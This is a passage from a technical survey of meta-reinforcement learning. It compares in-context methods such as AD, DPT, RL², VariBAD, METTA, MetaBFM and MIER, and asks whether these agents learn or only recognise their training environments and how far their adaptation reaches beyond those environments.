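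SCARED was compared with a safe version of AD, which imitates logs from a safe reinforcement-learning algorithm. In a grid world with 25 hidden obstacles, safe AD improved in both return and cost, but more slowly than SCARED. With simulated vehicles, its return improved but its cost did not fall, and with a simulated ant, its return fell and its cost rose. SCARED kept nearly all episodes within budget. Imitation is at a disadvantage here because the early part of each log comes from an algorithm that has not yet learned what is dangerous.

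### Language models with several attempts

Researchers have begun to train language models across repeated attempts, as in RL², using live attempts instead of logs. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection that is added to its context, and success in a later attempt also counts towards the reward for earlier ones. On Minesweeper, its success rate rose from 44.1% after one attempt to 74.4% after three, while the best model trained on single attempts went from 52.0% to 55.1%. On two kinds of household task absent from training, it succeeded in 81.0% and 50.2% of cases, against 58.1% and 36.0% for the model trained on single attempts, although one of these tasks, cooling an object, resembled a training task, heating one. Keeping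 only the reflections in context, without the record of the attempts, raised the Minesweeper score to 80.5%. Training took about twice as long because the attempts have to run one after another. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* separates training and test tasks more sharply, training on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and testing on Mastermind and mazes. *MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to environments with several agents, where the model has to adapt to how the others behave.

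### Learning or recognising

Many researchers suspect that these networks run a learning algorithm in their forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. Alternatively, the network may recognise which training environment it is in, or which one its environment most resembles, and act accordingly. Moeini and colleagues argue that most earlier meta-RL works through this kind of recognition and that in-context reinforcement learning goes further.

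A forward pass can certainly run a learning algorithm. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified Transformer that estimates the value of a state from transitions in its context. With certain weights, each layer performs one update of temporal-difference learning, a standard way to learn values:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_i \left(R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{i+1} - w_l^\top \phi_i\right)\phi_i,$$

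where $\phi_i$ describes state $i$, $\phi_{i+1}$ the state that follows and $l$ counts the layers. Take the robot that earns 1 per step and never leaves its single state, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first layer estimates its value as 1, the second as 1.9, the third as 2.71, and the estimates approach the true value of 10. Twenty layers reach 8.8.

They prove that these weights minimise the training loss, which helps explain why ordinary training might find them. The proof applies to a Transformer without the usual softmax, given a context that lists every state. It covers evaluating a fixed policy but not choosing actions, and other weights might minimise the loss equally well.

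Recognition comes close to describing DPT's method. In the small bandit there are only three environments, and DPT's percentages are the probabilities of each. This is still learning in a useful sense, and if training covered every possible bandit, recognition and learning would be indistinguishable. The two explanations make different predictions only in environments that training left out.

Suppose B now pays 40% of the time and the other two arms 10%. No training environment looked like this, and every arm loses more often than it wins. DPT reads a run of losses on B as evidence for A or C, switches, sees them lose even faster, and comes back. In the long run it pulls B only two thirds of the time and earns 0.3 per pull, however long its context becomes. UCB settles on B and approaches 0.4. The guarantee for DPT has the same gap. Lee and colleagues bound the reward it loses over $K$ episodes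 by

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(C\,H^{3/2} S\sqrt{AK}\right),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $C$ limits how much more common any environment is in testing than in training. For an environment that never occurs in training, no finite $C$ exists.

Much of the usual evidence fits both explanations. Returns that rise with context fit both because recognition also improves with evidence. Vintix II's finding that the spread of the network's actions narrows as the context grows fits both too. Tests on new goals in Dark Room are also weak evidence. Moeini and colleagues compare them to training on the black squares of a chessboard and testing on the white ones, where a network can interpolate between goals it knows.

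Laskin and colleagues ran the best-known experiment that tries to separate the two, using a ten-armed bandit. The good arms were mostly odd-numbered in 95% of the training problems and mostly even-numbered in 95% of the test problems. AD did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it was trained to imitate, while RL² did not adapt. An ideal recogniser could also adapt to the test problems. Even-numbered arms were good in about 5% of training problems, so it would start with odds of 19 to 1 against them. If each win on an arm quadruples its odds, as in the small bandit, three wins are enough to overturn that. This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that memory of the training problems can't explain such a result. The comparison with RL² is more informative. UCB treats all arms alike, and AD seems to have copied this equal treatment as well as the choices it led to.

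Moeini and colleagues designed a harder test for spatial environments, in which goals and obstacles lie mostly near the centre of the map in training and mostly near the edge in testing. Safe AD still improved with experience in the grid world, which would not be expected from interpolation alone. The separation is incomplete because their formula gives every cell some chance of holding a goal in training. Zhang and colleagues trained on six types of grid world and tested on four others, and both AD and CV-ICRL improved over the episodes. The test tasks share objects and rules with the training tasks, so a network could reuse parts of what it learned in training.

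*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats selecting the right task and generalising to new ones as two components of the same ability, and finds that they can conflict. Training distributions with more rare tasks improve selection but harm generalisation when data are limited. This combined view fits the experiments on AD and DPT better than either explanation alone. A bandit like the one with payoffs of 40% and 10% would be a sharper test than any of these experiments, because exact recognition would produce a specific score, and a network that exceeds that score must be doing something else.

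## How far adaptation reaches beyond the training environments

Agents that have learned to learn differ most from agents that only recognise their training environments when they face something that training left out. An environment can have one of four degrees of novelty. For example, a simulated cheetah might be trained to run at target speeds between 0 and 1.5 metres per second.

- A new draw is another random speed from the same range.
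- A gap is a part of the range that training skipped, for instance 0.75 if all the training speeds were below 0.5 or above 1.
- An outside value lies beyond the range, such as 2.5.
- A new kind of variation changes something that never varied in training. One of the cheetah's joints might start to turn the wrong way.

Whether a test environment lies in a gap between training values or outside their range can depend on how one describes the hidden parameter. In Ant-wind, the five test winds fill a gap in the circle of training directions. But no training wind pushes more than 59% as hard in the direction of the middle test wind as that wind itself does, so a network that represents winds as forces has to extrapolate.

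### What the benchmarks test

Most standard benchmarks test new draws from the training distribution. Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm skills such as opening a drawer, has versions that test both small and large departures from training. ML1 varies the positions of the object and the goal within a single skill. ML10 trains on ten skills and ML45 on 45, and each tests on five others. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gives the example of an arm that learned to close a drawer and must open one in the test.

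| Benchmark | Degree of newness | What a good score shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah or ant, forward and backward | None | The agent can tell two known environments apart |
| Cheetah speeds or ant directions, split at random | New draw | It can infer a number and interpolate |
| Meta-World ML1 | New draw | It can find a hidden goal for a skill it has |
| Ant-wind | Gap | It can interpolate over a wide stretch |
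| AdA's 1,000 random test worlds | New draw from an enormous range | It can work out new combinations of familiar rules |
| Meta-World ML10 and ML45 | New kind of variation | Its skills carry over to related ones |

*Meta-World* (2019) reported these success rates, in per cent, for three early methods:

| | ML10, training | ML10, test | ML45, training | ML45, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
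| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 39.9 |
| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| PEARL | 23.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 22.0 |

On ML10, RL² succeeded almost twice as often as MAML in training but was only four percentage points ahead on the test skills. Its 35.8% test success rate is equivalent to fully solving fewer than two of the five skills. *Meta-World+* (2025) reran both methods on a cleaned-up benchmark, found no statistical difference between them under the newer reward functions, and called their overall performance modest. It recommends new benchmarks that fill the gap between ML1 and the larger sets.

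*METTA* has since reported success rates above 50% on the test skills of both ML10 and ML45, up to about 40 points ahead of other methods. This is progress on new skills, but it is less clear how much of it comes from adaptation. The agent can see the goal's coordinates in these tests, so it only has to work out which skill the scene requires. Switching off the memory updates that METTA makes during an episode hardly changed its ML10 score. In ML1 Push, where the goal is hidden, the same change sharply lowered success in the first episode, and 25 episodes did not close the gap.

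### How many training environments

A random test environment can still fall into a gap if there are few training environments. The largest gap averages 49 degrees with 10 random goals on a semicircle, and 19 degrees with 40. In the version that Dorfman and colleagues used, the rewarded area around a goal covers about 23 degrees, so 40 goals more or less cover the arc.

*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) trained VariBAD on fixed sets of such goals and tested it on 50 others. VariBAD's original experiments had instead drawn new environments throughout training. VariBAD was close to optimal with 40 training goals but failed with 10.

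To fill the gaps, they estimate the distribution of environments by placing a small bell curve on each training environment:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}\left(x;\, x_i,\, h^2 I\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the hidden parameter of training environment $i$ and $h$ is the width of the curves. The agent then also trains in environments drawn from $\hat f$. In practice the hidden parameters are unknown, so VariBAD Dream puts the curves on the embeddings that the encoder outputs at the end of an episode, and VariBAD's decoder supplies the rewards and next states. Over 15 runs this gave a modest improvement with 20 and 30 training goals. It didn't rescue the agent with 10. Mixing the embeddings of known environments worked less well, perhaps because a point halfway between two goals on the arc lies inside the semicircle, where there are never any goals.

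The same idea gives a bound on the regret, the expected loss compared with a Bayes-optimal agent that knows the true distribution. With probability at least $1 - 1/n$,

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2\,C_{\max}\,T\,|\Theta|\,C_d \left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha + d}}.$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step, $T$ is the number of steps in a trial, $|\Theta|$ is the size of the parameter range, $C_d$ is a constant, and $d$ is the number of hidden parameters. The exponent $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how smooth the distribution is. With $\alpha = 1$, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes eight times as many environments when there is one hidden parameter and 128 times as many when there are five.

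The bound's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how one counts the parameters. In a grid of 25 cells with five actions and two possible rewards, $d$ would be 3,375 if every transition and reward probability could vary freely, and the bound would be useless. If only the goal moves, two coordinates are enough. Rimon and colleagues prove a second bound for families that vary mainly along a few directions, and its exponent depends on the number of those directions.

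An earlier bound by Tamar and colleagues shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ regardless of the number of parameters, but it contains a factor $q^T$, where $q$ is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same outcome in two environments. With $q = 2$ and $T = 20$ steps, this factor is about a million. On the semicircle it is infinite, because a reward that is certain in one environment is impossible in another.

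Both results concern new draws. The proof by Rimon and colleagues starts from

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2\,C_{\max}\,T \int |f(x) - \hat f(x)|\,dx,$$

where $f$ is the distribution of test environments. If the test environments don't overlap with those the agent trained on, the integral is 2 and the bound is four times the largest possible total cost. More training environments of the same sort can't help with that.

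### Meta-learning or fine-tuning

When the new environment requires a new skill, fine-tuning a multi-task policy is simpler than early meta-RL and works at least as well. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) trained one policy on all the training environments together, then continued ordinary reinforcement learning in the new one. They compared this with RL², PEARL and Reptile (a first-order relative of MAML), using image observations for all agents.

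| | Training | Test | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coinrun, a platform game | 100 to 10,000 levels | 20 other levels | Fine-tuning did best, Reptile improved less, RL² did not improve |
| RLBench, a simulated robot arm | 10 tasks | One other task, in five splits | Fine-tuning matched Reptile and clearly beat PEARL and training from scratch |
| Atari games | Up to 10 games | Five other games | Results varied by game, and training from scratch was competitive |

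In Coinrun, policies trained on more levels performed better both before and after fine-tuning. On RLBench, where rewards are sparse, fine-tuning worked on new tasks without any demonstrations of them. The Atari results show that pre-training can fail to help at all when two environments have little in common.

On a new task, PEARL started about as well as the other pre-trained agents but did not improve from there. Its training tasks involved objects that look different, such as a button and a stack of cups, so the policy could tell the tasks apart without the encoder. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the encoder therefore never learned anything useful.

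The comparison also provides limited evidence about fast adaptation. Mandi and colleagues deliberately chose environments that can be identified from a single observation, so the agent doesn't need the inference that PEARL and RL² are designed for. The adaptation budgets were large, at two million steps per level in Coinrun and 100,000 per Atari game. Fine-tuning would improve a policy little after only two episodes in an unknown wind.

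Results from environments closer to the training ones also favor fine-tuning when adaptation budgets are long. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, VariBAD with fixed weights failed outside its training range but mostly recovered once gradient steps updated the weights. Mandi and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning beat RL² and MAML on ML10 and ML45. METTA's published comparisons include no fine-tuned multi-task policy, so they don't show whether this still holds for stronger methods. An agent can combine the two approaches by using memory for the first episodes and updating its weights if it stays in the environment.

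### One policy for every environment

A cheaper rival is domain randomisation, which does without adaptation and settles for one policy that works on average. Biedenkapp describes a stricter version that prepares for the worst environment,

$$\max_\pi \,\min_d\, J(\pi, d),$$

where $J(\pi,d)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ when the hidden parameter is $d$. He warns that such policies become very conservative.

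Three of the Ant-wind policies whose returns appeared earlier show how much return a single fixed policy can give up. Across winds 1, 11 and 16, policy 15 has the highest average return, 356, but earns −5 in its worst wind. Policy 12 averages 217 and never earns less than 151. An agent that identified the wind and picked the best of the three policies for it would average 608. The benefit of adapting depends on the environment family. In Swimmer, one policy was best in nearly every current, so adapting could gain almost nothing.

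Robotics relies heavily on domain randomisation to move policies from simulators to hardware, because it requires no further steps on the robot after training. Biedenkapp instead favours a policy that takes the hidden parameter as an input, either measured by a sensor or estimated from recent history. He points to recent work in which such policies generalised on real robots. Estimating the parameter from history is the same inference that PEARL and VariBAD perform, though usually with a shorter history and no attempt to explore.

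If a sensor does supply the parameter, knowledge of the physics can replace some of the training environments. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train in a single environment with parameter $c_0$ and turn each recorded transition into one for a nearby parameter $c$:

$$s'_c \;\approx\; s' + \frac{\partial s'}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0).$$

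They correct the reward in a similar way. The designer has to know the derivative, for example from the equations of motion. For a point robot with $s' = s + a + w$, the derivative with respect to the wind is 1, so a step recorded in still air can be corrected exactly for any wind. If the force grew with the square of the wind speed, the derivative in still air would be zero and the method would make no correction for wind.

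Chapman and colleagues prove that the resulting error in $Q$ grows at most with the square of $\|c - c_0\|$. The proof requires a small discount factor. For the point robot, a policy whose action changes by 0.1 when the state changes by 1 requires $\gamma$ below 0.91, which corresponds to looking about eleven steps ahead. They say the method generalises about as well as domain randomisation while training in only one environment.

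### Fitting a reward at test time

So far, what was new was mostly the dynamics, or a skill as a whole. Behaviour foundation models, whose policies $\pi_z$ train without rewards, prepare for new rewards instead. The kind described here learns features $\phi(s)$ of each state and the successor features of each policy, which are the discounted sum of the features it will encounter:

$$\psi(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_z}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\right].$$

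If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = \phi(s)^\top z$, then multiplying each term by $z$ gives the expected return, so

$$Q(s,a,z) = \psi(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

Training draws many vectors $z$ and improves $\pi_z$ on each of these imaginary rewards. When a real reward appears, the agent only has to find the $z$ that fits it,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \left(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\right)^2,$$

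and run $\pi_{z^*}$. The field calls this zero-shot reinforcement learning, although the fit needs examples of the reward.

Suppose the two features are forward speed and height. A robot gets a reward of −0.5 when both are 1, and 0.5 when it stands still at height 1. The only $z$ that fits is $(-1,\, 0.5)$, so the reward is for moving backward while staying upright. A policy that walks forward, with successor features $(20, 10)$, has a value of −15. One that walks backward, with $(-20, 10)$, has a value of 25. The robot can choose between them without trying either for this reward. But if the reward depended on which foot touched the ground, no $z$ would fit.

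The usual procedure computes $z^*$ from a large reward-labelled dataset, which an agent in a new environment doesn't have. OptiBFM, a 2025 method, instead fits $z$ to the rewards the agent collects as it acts. This makes behaviour models a direct alternative to meta-RL, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* compares the two and then combines them.

### The MetaBFM experiments

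The comparison uses ColorGrid, a grid where each cell has its own reward and the agent sees the cells' labels in scrambled order. Each scrambling creates different dynamics because moving to the next cell can make the observed position jump anywhere. The agent has six episodes to find the best cell and stay there.

With a single scrambling, the behaviour model adapted to new rewards as well as to any others, as expected, since it never uses reward labels. With several scramblings, its performance collapsed because it averages over their dynamics, a problem Bobrin and colleagues had already found. The meta-RL agent, a variant of RL², could handle new scramblings and new rewards only after training on a wide variety of both. Both methods learned from data recorded by a random policy, which puts meta-RL at some disadvantage.

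To fix the behaviour model, the paper adds an environment embedding, which a Transformer computes from the history. The Transformer is trained to recover the action that led from one state to the next and to predict a compressed version of the next state. The behaviour model receives the embedding as part of its state. In ColorGrid, this restored adaptation, and results on unseen pairs of scramblings and rewards improved as the number of training pairs grew.

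In a harder test, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid had to follow recorded human movements under varying wind and gravity. The table shows the average error in joint positions.

| | In distribution | Out of distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without varying wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Trained with varying wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| The same, with the environment embedding | 121.5 | 145.9 |

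Varied training without an embedding behaved like domain randomisation, performing slightly worse than unvaried training under familiar conditions and far better under unfamiliar ones. Adding the embedding recovered 72% of the performance lost in distribution. Out of distribution, it reduced the error by only 4%, so most of the improvement there came from the variety of the training data.

MetaBFM then joins the two approaches in one policy, which maximises

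$$(1-\alpha)\,\psi(s,a,z)^\top z \;+\; \alpha\,Q_R(s,a).$$

The second value function, $Q_R$, has a memory and learns from a mixture of real rewards, with weight $\beta$, and a curiosity bonus for reaching new states, with weight $1-\beta$. The policy takes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as inputs and trains with many settings of both. It is an ordinary meta-RL agent when both are 1, and it explores when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. When both are 0, it fits $z$ to the rewards it has seen and acts according to that $z$.

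In ColorGrid, the fitted mode avoided meta-RL's overfitting when there were few training rewards, and the meta-RL mode matched the ordinary meta-RL agent when there were many training rewards. In the next test, a point robot had to find a goal on a circle while an unknown wind pushed it. Training covered all wind directions but no goals in the upper-left quarter. MetaBFM nearly matched meta-RL for goals in the other three quarters. For goals in the missing quarter, the fitted mode did much better than meta-RL and was still improving after 20 episodes, although training trials had lasted three episodes. The reward in these tasks rises smoothly towards the goal, so even a robot that starts off in the wrong direction collects data for the fit.

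On the simulated walker, the fitted mode also learned to crouch and to walk in a crouch, although training had rewarded neither. It was noticeably worse than the meta-RL mode at plain walking.

MetaBFM's adaptation reached its limit on Meta-World. It was nearly perfect on six ML1 skills. On ML45 it matched meta-RL on the 45 training skills but failed on the five test skills, where the fitted mode's success rate stayed near zero at every noise setting tried. These results aren't directly comparable with METTA's because MetaBFM, unlike METTA, did not observe the goal. An easier test used a new reward for moving the gripper to a hidden point that the agent had already reached while exploring. Across all 50 scenes, the fitted mode kept improving well past the two episodes of a training trial, while the other two modes stayed near chance. These Meta-World results come from a single training run.

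So the agent can handle a new reward if it learned the required behaviour during training. Fitting $z$ selects among learned behaviours and cannot create new ones. The paper lists the choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as an open problem, since the right setting depends on whether the reward is familiar, which the user of a deployed agent may not know.

### Learning on in an unfamiliar environment

If the agent lacks the right behaviour, it has to keep training, which is difficult with little new data. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that a model of the environment is easier to adapt than a policy, because the model learns by supervised prediction. Its method, MIER, has two stages in a new environment.

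1. The agent collects 200 to 400 transitions, one or two episodes. Gradient steps adjust an embedding $z$ so that a learned model predicts them better:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat p(s', r \mid s, a, z)\right].$$

The policy takes $z$ as an input. Meta-training sets the starting value of $z$, as in MAML, so that a few steps are enough to adapt to a familiar environment.

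2. If the environment is unfamiliar, the policy may not know what to do with the new $z$. MIER therefore goes back to the states stored from all the training environments, lets the current policy choose actions there, and has the adapted model supply the next states and rewards. The policy continues to train on this synthetic experience with an ordinary off-policy algorithm.

The second stage needs computation but no further interaction with the environment. Since the model predicts only one step from a real state, its errors can't build up along a simulated episode. They can still make the policy worse, so MIER sets aside a fifth of the new transitions and uses the model only if it predicts them well enough.

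Mendonca and colleagues tested three kinds of unfamiliar task, with three runs each. Cheetahs trained at speeds up to 1.5 or 2.5 metres per second had to run at 2.5 to 3. Ants trained to walk in directions covering three quarters of a circle had to walk in directions from the remaining quarter. In the third test, some of the robot's joints turned the wrong way, always including at least one that had worked normally throughout training.

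MIER matched the best earlier method on the nearer speeds and beat the earlier methods in the other tests. Returns fell for every method as the target moved further from the training range. The synthetic experience helped at both speeds and with reversed joints. For the ant with reversed joints, it accounted for all of MIER's gain over PEARL, because adjusting $z$ alone did no better than PEARL. As with other learned models, predictions are less reliable for situations the data doesn't cover. If a robot falls over in its first two episodes, for example, the model has to predict normal walking from data about falling.

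MetaSTAR also uses a learned world model, but before deployment. In out-of-distribution tests, it reached a high return within the first episode and stayed there for the remaining four. Its developers attribute this to cautious value estimates and simulated episodes, which together keep the policy from collapsing in unknown states. A robust policy would produce the same pattern without adapting further, so the result is little evidence of how much the agent learned after the first episode.

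METTA never stops updating. Its memory is a small network, and at every step of an episode the weights $M$ of this network take a gradient step on a prediction problem of their own:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\nabla_M\, \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|f_M(k_t) - v_t\right\|^2,$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are two learned views of the latest observation, action and reward. In a maze with reward only at the goal, switching these updates off lowered test success a great deal. Although they are gradient steps, the consistency argument for MAML doesn't carry over to them. They make the memory better at predicting $v_t$, and only meta-training ensures that this is useful for earning reward. METTA also resets the weights after each episode and carries forward only a summary.

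A deployed robot may receive no reward to learn from, and *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) defines the adaptation problem for this case. A trained policy encounters altered friction, a heavier payload or rocky ground, and the update rule may use only what is available as the robot runs, which excludes rewards and labels. The rule can change the policy's weights, the observations it receives, or both. Without rewards, a robot can detect a change in how it moves, such as its feet slipping more, but not a change in its task, such as its owner now wanting it to walk backward.

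All of these methods are easier to use if someone knows that the environment is unfamiliar. MIER checks the adapted model's accuracy on held-out transitions, but this can miss an unfamiliar environment, because the model can fit it well even when the policy acts poorly there. Watching VariBAD's prediction errors, as Zintgraf and colleagues suggest, would detect new dynamics. To detect new rewards, an agent could compare the rewards it receives with those its fitted $z$ predicts. It could then switch from the meta-RL mode to the fitted one, or to further training if neither mode explains the rewards.
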